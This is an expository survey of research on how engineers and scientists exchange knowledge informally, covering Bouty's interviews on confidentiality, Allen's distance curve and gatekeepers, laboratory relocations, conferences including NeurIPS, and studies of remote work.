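An engineer also considers whether the information is his to give. One researcher said he would refuse to answer even the simplest question about a colleague's subject, because he did not know what was confidential. The colleague himself sometimes gave out information if he got enough in return. Young researchers were usually the most cautious, but they also made the worst blunders because they did not realise how valuable a remark was. This may help explain why newcomers in Aalborg learned less of value from their contacts.

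How much researchers shared depended on how well they knew the other person. They offered acquaintances fairly common information and watched what they got in return. They helped old friends without keeping count, and only with them did they share what Bouty calls "hot" information, such as the progress of current projects. Even people who knew each other shared less when their firms competed.

One researcher had a friend at a non-competing company that was secretly discussing a project with the researcher's employer. He warned the friend to be careful. When his employer broke off the talks without explanation, he told the friend why and shared some of the information behind the decision.

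Bouty (2000) concludes in *Interpersonal and interaction influences on informal resource exchanges between R&D researchers* that strategic resources can pass only between people who know and trust each other. Schrader found no clear link between friendship and helping in his steel survey, but he studied requests in general, and trust may matter only for the most sensitive ones.

Bouty also says that researchers never knowingly give away what they consider confidential. This claim is hard to disprove, because a researcher who has told a friend something can always decide afterward that it was not confidential. People are also unlikely to describe a serious betrayal to an interviewer. Her accounts are good evidence of how researchers reason, but they cannot show how often each kind of exchange happens.

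### What conversations carry

Together with the steel studies, this research suggests that informal conversations carry five kinds of knowledge.

| What passes | Typical example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers | Who knows about a problem, who is hiring, what other firms are working on | Good. General knowledge was the most common kind in Aalborg, though the category was vague |
| Confirmation | Learning that something works, or is not worth trying, without learning how | Weak. Anecdotes only, because no survey asked about it |
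| Solutions to common problems | How to clear a jam or start up a standard machine | Good in steel and wine, weaker in Aalborg |
| Details of current projects or new products | What a rival's next phone will contain | Fair. About 10 per cent of engineers in Aalborg and 4.5 per cent in Brescia, on different questions |
| A firm's central secrets | A process on which its advantage depends | Weak. A few cases, and no measure of how often it happens |

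Confirmation is easy to overlook because it sounds like gossip. One researcher in Bouty's study got foreign competitors talking about the technique behind their new product, then asked whether they planned to sell it. They did not, because customers wanted to license the technology instead. He took this to mean that there was no market for such a product. That could save his company the cost of developing one, although he had learned nothing about how to make it.

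The evidence is strongest for solutions to common problems, because Schrader asked specifically about technical help, as did Giuliani and Bell. More Aalborg engineers reported learning about new products than about standard equipment, which fits this poorly. But most of them designed products rather than running machines, and some may have counted a solution to a common problem as general knowledge.

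Central secrets sometimes get out, as the minimill's $140 rolling method did. No survey of engineers has measured how often this happens, and the engineers involved have good reason not to report it.

Knowledge that reaches only a few engineers can be worth more than knowledge that reaches many. If a hundred engineers each get a tip that saves a day's work, they save a hundred days in total, while a single design that spares a team of five a year's work saves about ten times as much. What the sceptic's nine engineers learned could therefore matter more than the useful things the other 98 learned, but Dahl and Pedersen did not measure the effect on the firms, and they acknowledge that little is known about it.

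## Distance and gatekeepers in research laboratories

News that an engineer hears from a friend at another firm may be useless to him but valuable to a colleague. Whether it reaches the colleague depends on who talks to whom inside the firm. Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (not the Robert Allen who named collective invention) studied this in the laboratories of large American companies from 1963 to 1973 and collected his results in the book *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977).

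### The Allen curve

Allen asked engineers and scientists which colleagues they communicated with in their work, and compared the answers with the distance between their desks. Suppose 400 pairs of people in a laboratory sit about 20 metres apart, and six of these pairs discuss technical matters at least once a week. The chance of weekly communication at 20 metres is then 1.5 per cent.

Allen plotted the chance that two people would communicate in a given week against the distance between them. The resulting graph is known as the Allen curve. The version in his course slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, covers distances up to 100 metres. Even the nearest neighbours had less than a one-in-four chance of communicating, and Allen put the limit for weekly technical communication at about 50 metres.

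*Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination* (Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman, 2008) gives an approximate formula for the curve. The chance that two engineers talk in a given week is approximately k/d², where d is the distance between them in metres and k is a constant that a researcher would have to estimate for each laboratory. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the chance by about three-quarters. If k were 6, a value chosen here only for illustration, the chance would be 6 per cent at 10 metres, 1.5 per cent at 20 metres and about 0.2 per cent at 50 metres.

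The formula fails at very short distances because, with these figures, it gives a chance of contact above 100 per cent for desks less than about 2.5 metres apart. It also covers only one pair of people, and an engineer usually has more colleagues at 20 metres than at 10. If ten people sit about 10 metres from him and forty sit about 20 metres away, he can expect 0.6 contacts a week with each group. Distant colleagues can therefore matter a good deal in total, although contact with any one of them is unlikely.

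Allen and colleagues stress that even people who sit close together are unlikely to communicate unless they have some other connection. Allen therefore drew separate curves for pairs in the same department and pairs in different departments. He also related the chance that two members of a department communicate to the inverse of the department's size. An engineer who can keep up with about five colleagues talks to half of the others in a department of 11, but only a tenth of them in a department of 51.

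Being on different floors also reduced communication. In other course slides on the MIT OpenCourseWare site, Allen calls vertical separation "disastrous for communication" because people come to think of their own floor as the whole building. At a three-floor agricultural research institute, people on different floors had at most a 4 per cent chance of communicating in a given week. Allen thought an atrium could help by letting people see one another.

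Managers usually seat people together because their work overlaps, so the curve overstates how much more people would talk if they sat closer. Comparing pairs within one department removes some of this bias, but members of the same project still tend to sit together. A better test would study people whose seats were assigned for reasons unrelated to their work.

### Paris laboratories that had to move

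*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studies laboratory moves at the Jussieu university campus in Paris. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate agency removed the asbestos from the campus between 1997 and 2014 and moved the laboratories in five waves. The laboratories often had to leave at short notice and had little say in where they went. As a result, 383 pairs of laboratories came to share a building and 248 stopped sharing one.

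Catalini used 39,527 publications to see which laboratories wrote papers together, and compared each pair before and after a move. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome | Pairs that came to share a building | Pairs that stopped sharing one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a joint paper in a given year | 3.5 times as high | No clear change |
| Overlap in the literature each laboratory cited in its own papers | Rose after two years or more | Fell |
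| Chance that joint work ranked in the most-cited quarter of papers | 1.36 times as high | Lower |

The extra joint papers began to appear at least two years after a move. Collaboration had not been rising beforehand, as would be expected if laboratories had arranged to move next to their partners. Before the asbestos work, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely as others to write papers together. During the moves this gap shrank to 14 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that much of the original gap came from laboratories that had settled near the people they wanted to work with.

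Catalini concludes that being close mainly helps scientists find one another, and that once they have met they can keep working together from different buildings. If so, a shared building should matter most to laboratories that did not already read the same literature. The estimates point that way, with a clearer rise for pairs in dissimilar fields than for pairs in similar ones. But both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

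The fall in shared references is harder to explain if scientists need to meet only once. Separated laboratories still wrote papers together, but in the rest of their work they increasingly read different things. Everyday contact seems to influence what people think is worth working on. Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who had expected a career in statistics until he got an office near Paul Samuelson's. Solow said that talking regularly with Samuelson had moved his interests towards economics.

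These results concern joint papers, which need much more commitment than a conversation. Only about 0.4 per cent of the pairs wrote one in any year. The moves did not increase collaboration across the campus as a whole, because laboratories lost more joint work with laboratories farther away than they gained with their new neighbours. The laboratories also all belonged to one university, so they had little reason to keep secrets from one another.

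### Start-ups on the same corridor

In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied distance between separate companies, using 251 start-ups that rented offices in a five-floor technology hub in the United States between August 2014 and January 2017. The hub gave each vacant office to a start-up from a waiting list that gave priority to technology companies and local firms. The start-ups therefore did not choose their neighbours, and pairs with offices close together had no more in common than other pairs.

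Roche and colleagues looked for signs of advice in the web technologies that start-ups adopted, because they could not listen to conversations. They used a database that records weekly which web technologies a company's site runs, such as tools for counting visitors or tracking errors. They counted a possible case of learning whenever a start-up began to use a technology that another start-up on its floor already used.

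Start-ups less than 20 metres' walk apart were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a technology from each other than pairs farther apart on the floor. Pairs more than 20 metres apart on the same floor were generally no more likely to do so than pairs on different floors. The exception was pairs 21 to 30 metres apart whose shortest route ran through a kitchen or another common area, which also adopted more of each other's technologies, presumably because they met there.

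Neighbours seem to have been giving advice, because the effect was stronger where a start-up had many similar products to choose from or was buying a type of product it had never used, and it vanished where there were few options. Three error-tracking tools may look much alike on their makers' websites, but somebody who has used one for six months can say what goes wrong with it. This confirms earlier evidence of such advice, which had been only anecdotal.

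A salesman who visited the hub might have sold the same tool to several neighbours. Roche and colleagues point out that sales events drew start-ups from the whole building, which would make distance seem less important than it was. When they counted only technologies that the neighbour had adopted before joining the hub, the effect rose to 3.3 percentage points.

The hub held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people and recorded the order in which they arrived. Start-ups with nearby offices were more likely to attend the same lunches. Learning was greatest between pairs that attended together but differed in other ways, such as their customers or the technologies they already used. Similar start-ups gained less from being close, perhaps because they would have met anyway.

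Only 11 per cent of the pairs were in the same industry, so most givers lost no profit by sharing this advice. The choice of tool was not secret either, since it could be detected from the company's website and recorded in a database. A neighbour could add experience with the tool. The study is good evidence that people who often meet pass on such experience, but weak evidence that direct competitors would.

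### What email and messaging changed

Allen's first measurements date from before email, but distance still mattered among the start-ups in the hub. They worked in software, digital marketing and financial technology and could have messaged any other firm in the building, yet the person they learned from was usually less than 20 metres away.

Allen distinguished simple from complex information. An engineer can give a part number or a temperature by telephone, but people who need to discuss something complicated usually want to meet. In slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Allen notes that engineers use the telephone or email to arrange these meetings. On this account, email prevents wasted trips and settles simple questions, but people who see each other often also write to each other often.

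Messages do seem to help people who already know each other. The laboratories in Catalini's study kept writing joint papers after they were separated, and by then their scientists could exchange drafts by email. Catalini's data do not cover the same laboratories with and without email, so we cannot tell how much of this continued collaboration was due to email. The telephone had similarly helped the minimill engineers who met at association meetings.

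The evidence from Jussieu and the hub therefore suggests that email and messaging made contacts easier to keep but did much less to create them. Roche and colleagues use the term "initiation costs" for what stands in the way of a first conversation, such as not knowing whom to ask or feeling awkward about asking. A kitchen makes these conversations easier to start. A staff directory lists who works there, but not who recently worked on the problem an engineer has now.

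### The engineers whom colleagues consult

Allen also found that a few people took part in far more technical conversations than the rest. Allen and Cohen (1968) began the work on these people, the gatekeepers, in *Information flow in R & D laboratories*. Giuliani and Bell later compared Colchagua's most generous wineries to them.

Allen and Cohen mapped who talked to whom in two laboratories and identified the people at the centre of each network, who supplied the others with information. These people either used contacts outside the organisation more than their colleagues did, or read more of the technical literature.

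Allen repeated the comparison elsewhere, according to another set of slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. In nine of ten laboratories, the people who communicated most with colleagues read significantly more refereed journals than the other staff. In all seven laboratories where he asked about it, they also had significantly more regular informal contacts outside the organisation. Allen had picked these people for their conversations inside the laboratory, so his method did not guarantee that they would know more people outside it.

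Knowledge from outside reached most engineers in two steps, first to a gatekeeper and then from the gatekeeper to colleagues. Suppose a gatekeeper hears from a university friend about a coating that stops a certain alloy from cracking. A colleague in the next room has a cracked bracket, but he doesn't know the friend and would not have recognised his problem in the friend's description. The gatekeeper can tell him which of the company's parts the coating would suit and which furnace to try it in. The second step is partly translation, because the gatekeeper has to understand both what the outsider means and what the colleague needs.

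Gatekeepers need contacts both inside and outside the laboratory. Allen, Piepmeier and Cooney found in 1971 that those who linked a laboratory to foreign technology were usually people who had worked in another country and come home. Visiting engineers from abroad knew even more people in other countries, but too few in the laboratory to pass the knowledge on.

Allen described gatekeepers as the best technical performers in their organisations, approachable, and easy to identify because everyone knew who they were. Most were first-level supervisors or below. He thought that managers could not create gatekeepers, which is plausible, since a manager can give somebody a travel budget but cannot make colleagues want to consult that person.

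Taylor (1977), in *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development*, followed 184 engineers in one laboratory for five years and found the same two-step flow through gatekeepers that Allen had observed. Ettlie and colleagues compared three studies conducted over 15 years and found that first-line supervisors, once the main gatekeepers for new product ideas, now shared the role with senior managers and ordinary engineers, especially in small and medium-sized companies.

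### Development work and scientific research

A project does not necessarily do better because it has a gatekeeper. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, tested this at the research centre of a large American corporation, where 345 professionals worked on 61 projects. On one randomly chosen day in each of fifteen weeks, they asked everyone to list the people with whom they had talked about work, inside and outside the laboratory, and the response rate was 93 per cent. Both people reported the conversation in 68 per cent of the internal cases, but Katz and Tushman could not check the external ones in this way.

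They defined a gatekeeper as someone in the top fifth of staff for communication within the department and also in the top fifth for communication outside the company. If internal and external communication were unrelated, about 4 per cent of the staff, or 14 people, would have qualified by chance. Gatekeepers worked on 20 different projects, so there must have been at least 20 of them. This is modest support for Allen's view that the two kinds of communication go together, because someone who remembered and reported every conversation would also have scored highly on both.

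Katz and Tushman expected a gatekeeper's value to depend on the kind of work. Development and technical service, such as making a product cheaper, are "local" tasks. Each company has its own machines, customers and habits, and its engineers come to describe their problems in terms that outsiders misunderstand. Scientific research is "universal", so a chemist can discuss a reaction with a chemist at another company because both learned the same concepts and methods.

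Local projects with gatekeepers received higher performance ratings than local projects without them, while research projects with gatekeepers did worse than those without. The 1980 journal version of *External Communication and Project Performance* adds that research projects were most effectively linked to the outside when their members talked to outsiders directly.

Projects with gatekeepers probably did not do well just because gatekeepers are good engineers, since research projects should then have benefited too. A more serious limit is that the study covers one laboratory and compares projects that managers had not staffed at random. A research project might have had a gatekeeper because it was struggling and somebody had begun to look for outside help.

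Gatekeepers may also teach their colleagues whom to ask and how to put the question. Katz and Tushman reasoned that this teaching would make outside conversations useful for other members of a local project. If gatekeepers only carried messages, those conversations would be a waste of time, as several earlier studies had suggested. The study found some evidence that gatekeepers did teach. If so, a firm that relied on its gatekeepers alone for outside information would lose part of what they offer.

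The minimills are a partial exception to the division. Starting up a continuous caster is local work, but the superintendent in Schrader's account phoned a competitor who used the same machine. Firms with identical equipment share much of their technical language, even when no scientist would recognise it, which may be one reason know-how trading was so common in steel. Whether a task is local probably depends less on how scientific it is than on how many people elsewhere face the same problem in the same form.

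### Knowledge that goes out through the gatekeeper

Nearly all of this research is about knowledge coming into organisations. *Communication Patterns, Project Performance, and Task Characteristics* mentions that they also have to send information out, but Katz and Tushman's daily lists show only that two people talked, not who told whom what. The argument that follows is therefore inferred from what gatekeepers know and whom they meet.

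A gatekeeper talks to more colleagues than almost anyone else in the department, so he knows more about its projects, including those he does not work on. He also talks to more outsiders, who are unlikely to keep helping him unless he helps them, since the managers in Schrader's study preferred to help people who could help them later. The people who bring the most knowledge into a firm are thus also in the best position to pass its knowledge to outsiders, and they probably do share some in return.

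If that is right, a firm that stops its gatekeepers from talking to outsiders will reduce both flows. Suppose a gatekeeper gives rivals ten pieces of know-how in a year and receives ten in return. Each piece is worth 10 to the firm that receives it, and the firm that shares it loses 4 in competitive advantage. With a ban, the gatekeeper's firm avoids losing 40 but forgoes 100. If the gatekeeper would also have let slip an important secret, losing the firm another 80, the ban avoids losses of 120 and leaves the firm 20 better off. The decision depends on how likely such a slip is, which none of these studies measured.

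A ban on outside contacts should also do more harm to some projects than to others. On a development project, a ban that included the gatekeeper would cut off most of the useful outside knowledge, and exempting him would reduce the damage. On a research project every member's outside contacts matter, so a general ban would do more harm there, and exempting one person would not repair it. These predictions follow from Katz and Tushman's results, and a firm could test them by comparing projects before and after it changed its rules.

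Gatekeepers may be better than their colleagues at judging what to say, since they are usually established engineers, unlike the young researchers whose blunders Bouty described. But as first-level supervisors they may know little about the company's commercial plans, so Schrader's advice to tell engineers enough to judge a secret's value applies especially to them.

A ban on know-how trading does not stop a firm from losing knowledge when a gatekeeper resigns. Allen, like Gilson, thought that knowledge moves best when people change jobs. A rival that hires a gatekeeper gains someone who knows unusually much about his old employer's work and already has contacts across the industry. The old employer loses its link to those contacts, though some of his former colleagues may still phone him for advice.

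## Scientific conferences

Engineers make some of their outside contacts at conferences, as the minimill superintendent did at meetings of his engineers' association. A conference brings together, for a few days, people who work on the same subject, many of them for rival employers. Most of the papers can be read without attending, so a meeting must offer something more to be worth the cost.

### What a meeting adds to the paper

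A conference paper describes work as it stood when the author submitted it, often months earlier. In conversation between sessions, the author can describe later progress, including results that the employer has not yet cleared for publication.

At a conference, an author can also say what failed, which papers seldom report. Suppose a team knows of five possible solutions to a problem, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. On average, finding the right one takes three months. If someone tells the team that two of them don't work, the average falls to two months.

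Conferences also let people judge whom to call later, since a paper with six authors does not show which of them understands the method or would help a stranger. But these conversations can hurt an employer. At one association meeting, a minimill's staff gave away its $140 rolling method.

To measure these benefits, researchers have looked for events that stopped people from meeting. They cannot compare presented papers with unpresented ones, because organisers choose the better papers and ambitious authors apply more often.

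### The meeting that a hurricane cancelled

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so there was a complete list of papers that the organisers had accepted but nobody had presented.

De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared these papers with those from the association's meetings of 2009 to 2011. They subtracted the change over the same years at the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar event that took place as planned, to allow for anything else that made 2012 unusual. The two conference series included 29,142 papers in total.

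Cancelling the meeting reduced a paper's chance of being cited by about 3 percentage points after two years and 5 to 6 points after four. By then, 14.5 per cent of the meeting's papers had been cited at least once, so the estimate implies that about 20 per cent would have been if the meeting had gone ahead. Each paper also had about five fewer downloads.

The margin of error on the four-year figure runs from almost nothing to about 11 points. In a smaller sample of closely matched papers, the fall was nearly as large but could have been due to chance. But the estimate rose to 9 points when de Leon and McQuillin compared papers by the same author at different meetings.

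Authors gained in different ways. Those with few publications, or from less prominent universities, lost citations from political scientists in general, which suggests that presenting a paper and hearing comments helps such authors improve or finish it. Established authors lost citations mainly from people who would have been in the same session. For them the meeting seems to work as an advertisement, which is the clearer case of knowledge passing from speaker to listener.

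The same cancellation affected whom people worked with. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin followed 17,467 political scientists and found that those due to attend were 16 per cent less likely to write a later paper with another participant. The loss was in partnerships between universities, since colleagues in the same department could still meet. It was concentrated among people due to present on the same broad theme, although not in the same session.

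However, the participants did not clearly publish less. Some apparently found other co-authors, so one missed meeting changed who worked together more than how much they produced. The papers that participants did write together appeared in journals ranked about five places lower than papers by pairs whose meeting had gone ahead.

A boycott could also have biased the comparison. Before the storm, 1,109 academics signed a petition to boycott the meeting because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages, and only 30 of them registered. If the signatories were unusually good researchers, the 2012 papers would have been weaker even without the storm. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the signatories differed from other participants.

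This is close to a test of meetings alone, because political scientists could still email one another and read the papers online, and the association posted the printed programme to everyone. The association also cancelled the job interviews held alongside the meeting, but candidates that year found academic posts at the usual rate. The test cannot show whether competitors would talk as freely, since political scientists want others to use their results and have no rent to protect.

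### The boycott after the First World War

A much longer interruption began in 1914, when the First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept German and Austrian colleagues out of most international meetings until 1926. Germany had 70 delegates at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924.

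In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to study how losing access to the best foreign research affects scientists. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from enemy countries with scientists in the same country whose fields had relied on domestic research. In the United States, for example, biochemists had depended on foreign research and biologists on American research. Both groups lived through the same war, so a difference that emerged after 1914 probably came from the lost access.

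American biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers a year in leading journals than the comparison with biologists would predict. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent, and it fell most for the most productive scientists. Scientists cut off from this research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination.

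The break is directly visible in citations, where the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. Scientists more likely did not know about this work than refused to cite it out of patriotism. Patriotic scientists should also have stopped citing the enemy's pre-war papers, but citations to those did not fall disproportionately.

Journals also arrived late, which caused much of that ignorance independently of conferences. Iaria and colleagues measured the delay using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue.

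| Period | Time for a German chemistry journal to reach Harvard | International conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 26 days | German scientists attended |
| 1917 | About 500 days | Nearly all cancelled |
| 1919 | About 150 days | All barred Germans |
| 1921 | About 100 days | About 60% barred Germans |
| 1927 | Almost as fast as before the war | Fewer than 15% barred Germans |

The 30 per cent therefore measures the combined loss of journals, meetings, visits and goodwill, and only the hurricane study isolates the effect of a meeting. The years from 1921 to 1925 are the most useful for separating the causes, because journals then arrived only about three months late while half or more of the conferences were still closed to Germans. But a slump in the 1920s could also be a late effect of the missing journals or of the years scientists had spent out of touch.

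### What companies learn at computer science conferences

Baruffaldi and Poege (2024), in *Like Stars*, studied 4,800 companies that presented papers at or sponsored computer science conferences between 1996 and 2010. They asked whether a company's later patents were more likely to cite a paper if the paper had been presented at a conference where the company took part.

Companies go to conferences on subjects they already care about, so they would cite many of the papers anyway. Baruffaldi and Poege therefore matched each conference a company took part in with up to two that it did not, from the same year and field and of similar size and quality. On average, a company cited 0.17 per cent of the papers from both groups of conferences in its patents. Taking part in the same conference was associated with an increase of 0.12 percentage points, which is large relative to that average.

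An author might still choose a conference because a particular company would be there, so Baruffaldi and Poege used direct flights as an instrumental variable. Suppose a team in Zurich could present its paper at either of two similar conferences, and only one is a direct flight away. The direct flight makes the team more likely to go to that conference, but it doesn't affect whether a company from Seattle that is also going would find the paper useful. This method gave an estimate of 0.30 points. It may be higher because people put off by an awkward journey are hard to meet anywhere else.

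The benefit depended heavily on what the company did at the conference.

| What the company did | Increase in chance of citing a paper, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Presented one paper | 0.01 (could be chance) |
| Presented two to four papers | 0.87 |
| Presented five or more papers | 1.97 |
| Sponsored only | 0.36 (could be chance) |
| Sponsored and presented at least one paper | 2.98 |

Meeting the authors cannot have raised a typical paper's chance of being cited by 3 percentage points, the largest estimate, because companies that both sponsored and presented cited only about 0.9 per cent of the papers in the comparison. It may have had that effect for the minority of authors whose travel depended on a direct flight.

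Companies also choose which conferences to focus on, and one that sends five papers to a conference probably regards it as central to its business and would read the other papers closely anyway. Baruffaldi and Poege controlled for how similar each paper was to the company's own research. They also found the same pattern among the 50 companies with the most scientists, where a single paper or a sponsor's booth still brought no clear benefit. The pattern is therefore unlikely to reflect only differences between large and small companies, but attention to particular conferences could still explain part of it.

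The data list authors and sponsors but not the audience, so the table does not prove that people who only attend learn nothing. As a group, companies near the venue that had neither presented nor sponsored were also more likely to build on the papers in their own research, perhaps because their staff had gone to listen.

Two other results suggest that companies were meeting people as well as hearing papers. After the conference, companies became more likely to cite the authors' earlier work, which was already in print, and to write papers with them. Companies were no less likely, and perhaps more likely, to learn from a paper when its authors worked for another firm, but they were less likely to collaborate with those authors afterwards. This is consistent with rival firms learning from one another but working separately.

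### What company scientists will discuss

Patent citations trace only published work. To find out what they miss, Baruffaldi and Poege interviewed more than 50 people at a computer vision conference in Munich in 2018 and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in Vancouver in 2019.

Company scientists said they largely chose which conferences to attend and what to present. At most companies, colleagues reviewed papers for quality before submission, and patent staff often checked them too, because presenting an idea can prevent the company from patenting it later. The few product development researchers interviewed would neither present nor discuss their work, and some said such work was normally a trade secret.

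After a conference, many researchers wrote reports or gave talks for colleagues who had not attended. This spreads the gatekeeper's job among everyone who travels, although a written report will probably convey the content of the talks better than the knowledge of whom to phone.

Companies control what their engineers write in conference papers more closely than what they say in conversation. A reviewer can delete a paragraph before submission, but nobody reviews an engineer's answer to a question over coffee. It is unclear from the interviews how often engineers disclose too much in such answers.

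### Machine learning conferences in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS, in full the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, has become a very large meeting place for competing AI companies. Its organisers' fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025), gives 1,994 participants in 2013, 13,000 in 2019, 19,756 in 2024 and about 26,400 in 2025. (The 2025 total is approximate, and the separate figures for San Diego, Mexico City and online add up to about 900 more.)

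Corporate participation grew with the conference. Baruffaldi and Poege report that 84 sponsors paid $1.76 million in 2017, about twice the previous year's total. Google had 75 papers there, more than any other institution, and they estimate that its presence cost roughly $260,000. By 2021, Google reported more than 170 accepted papers and Meta reported 83.

As a conference grows, participants are less likely to meet any particular person by chance. Someone who talked to 100 people at random in 2013 had about a 5 per cent chance of meeting a given participant, compared with about 0.4 per cent among the roughly 24,500 in San Diego in 2025. People do not mix at random, but the larger the conference, the more they have to rely on existing acquaintances, appointments and smaller gatherings.

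Workshops are the official kind of smaller gathering. NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals for 2026, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102 (NeurIPS, 2026). According to its newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026), the conference is due to run in Sydney from 6 to 12 December and in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. This will spare many people a long flight, but researchers at different sites will not run into each other. If Campos and colleagues' result carries over, fewer new partnerships should form between people at different sites than between people at the same one.

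In 2025 the Laude Institute, which supports open AI research, ran an unofficial three-day lounge across the street from NeurIPS, with no formal stage. Karutis, in *Inside Laude Lounge @ NeurIPS 2025*, describes students showing early versions of their work and talking to senior figures such as Google's Jeff Dean. Papers leave out this sort of work, and it is easier to ask about in a small room.

Karutis repeatedly heard there that "openness at the frontier is narrowing", meaning that the leading labs share less of their best work. The account comes from the host, which used the event to announce another meeting on open research, and people worried about secrecy were probably more likely to attend. It is evidence of what some researchers believe. Counting papers would not settle whether they are right, because a lab could present as many papers as ever and leave out how it trains its best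 models.

If labs do present less of that work, they still have recruiting as a reason to attend. NeurIPS ran its own careers site for the 2025 conference and kept it open until February 2026. Companies were already recruiting there in 2019, using their booths to advertise jobs, mainly to doctoral students and young researchers, and to arrange interviews. Even heavy use of the careers site would therefore not show that recruiting has replaced research.

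Recruiters also depend on their companies' scientists. Several told Baruffaldi and Poege that going to conferences without scientists had failed because participants had little interest in talking to them. Large companies therefore planned to have scientists at the booth. A lab that publishes little about its best models but wants to hire at the conference will still have to send people who know how those models work, and candidates will ask them about it.

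## Remote work

Offices bring colleagues together most of the week and put them near cafés and bars where they may run into people from other firms. The COVID-19 pandemic ended much of this contact in March 2020. Before the pandemic, no more than 5 per cent of Americans worked from home more than three days a week, but by April 2020 as many as 37 per cent were doing so full-time. Few of them had chosen to, so researchers could use the change to test how much informal exchange depends on being in the same place. But schools and restaurants also closed, so researchers have had to separate the effects of working from home from those of other disruptions.

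Most of the studies use a single company's records, so they measure exchange between colleagues. There is much less evidence on exchange between firms.

### Microsoft's staff in separate groups

Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied the emails, instant messages, calls and meetings of more than 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States. They could see who communicated and when, but not what people wrote or said. About 18 per cent of staff had worked remotely before the company sent everyone home, according to a Berkeley press release, *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021). To separate the effects of remote work from those of the pandemic, Yang and colleagues subtracted the change in these employees' behaviour from the change among similar staff who had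 moved out of the office.

Yang and colleagues found that remote work at Microsoft cut the hours people spent in meetings and calls by about 5 per cent, even though those hours rose during the pandemic. For example, if people who already worked from home spent four more hours a week in meetings, and people who had just left the office spent three more, moving home would have reduced meeting time by an hour a week.

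Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time people spent with colleagues in other groups by about a quarter. They added new collaborators more slowly and formed more connections within their own groups. With fewer contacts in other groups, gatekeepers can pass on less of what they hear outside the firm.

For many of the effects, having colleagues at home mattered as much as working at home oneself. An engineer who returned to a half-empty office would therefore regain only part of what he had lost.

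The comparison assumes that the pandemic affected both groups alike, although experienced remote workers may have coped with it better. The data also leave out talk in corridors and at lunch, so they probably understate how much conversation disappeared.

### Comments on a colleague's code

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, measured what software engineers at a large American online retailer told one another. Colleagues had to review and comment on each program online before it went into use. Some teams sat in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because no desk near the team was free when somebody joined.

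While the offices were open, engineers on the single-building teams received 23.9 per cent more comments on each program than those on the split teams, a difference of about 1.9 comments. After the offices closed, this advantage shrank by about 1.5 comments, or 18.3 percentage points. These figures come from the June 2026 revision. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so the single-building teams were probably not just doing work that needed more review.

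Although all the engineers wrote these comments online, those who sat together asked more follow-up questions and consulted a wider range of people. Losing in-person contact therefore reduced written exchange as well.

Working in buildings a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart, which fits the steep Allen curve. Engineers in the same building also exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback if even one teammate sat in the other building, probably because the whole team then met by video.

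Giving feedback also took time. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, so a firm that counted only lines of code might have concluded that the office wasted their time. New and younger engineers received most of the extra comments. When the company later asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates were in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. Such bugs occurred in 3.5 per cent of programs.

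### Research teams in different cities

Working in an office might matter more for producing new ideas than for improving existing work through review comments. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread across several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They called a paper or patent disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on.

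About 28 per cent of papers by teams in one place were disruptive, compared with 22 per cent when members were more than 600 km apart. For patents, the figures were 67 and 55 per cent. These gaps partly reflect differences in field, team size and the people involved. With controls for these and other factors, the chance of being disruptive fell with distance only from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 per cent for patents.

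Lin and colleagues also examined 89,575 papers with statements of what each author did. The same scientists helped to conceive the research 63 per cent of the time when they worked with people in their own city and 51 per cent when they worked at a distance. Their part in performing experiments hardly changed. This suggests that people tend to form ideas together and then divide up the work. But a team that already has an idea may also look for a distant partner with a particular technique, in which case distance is not what kept the partner out of the early discussions.

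Most of this work predates the pandemic, so it cannot show what happened when whole laboratories switched to working from home. Distance also has benefits. Papers by distant teams received more citations on average, and *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) found notably more partnerships across national borders after 2020.

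### The trial at Trip.com

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, which found no harm from working at home part of the week. The company divided 1,612 engineers, marketing staff and finance staff by birthday. From August 2021 to January 2022, those born on odd-numbered days could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all week. Shanghai had very few COVID cases at the time, so the office was running normally.

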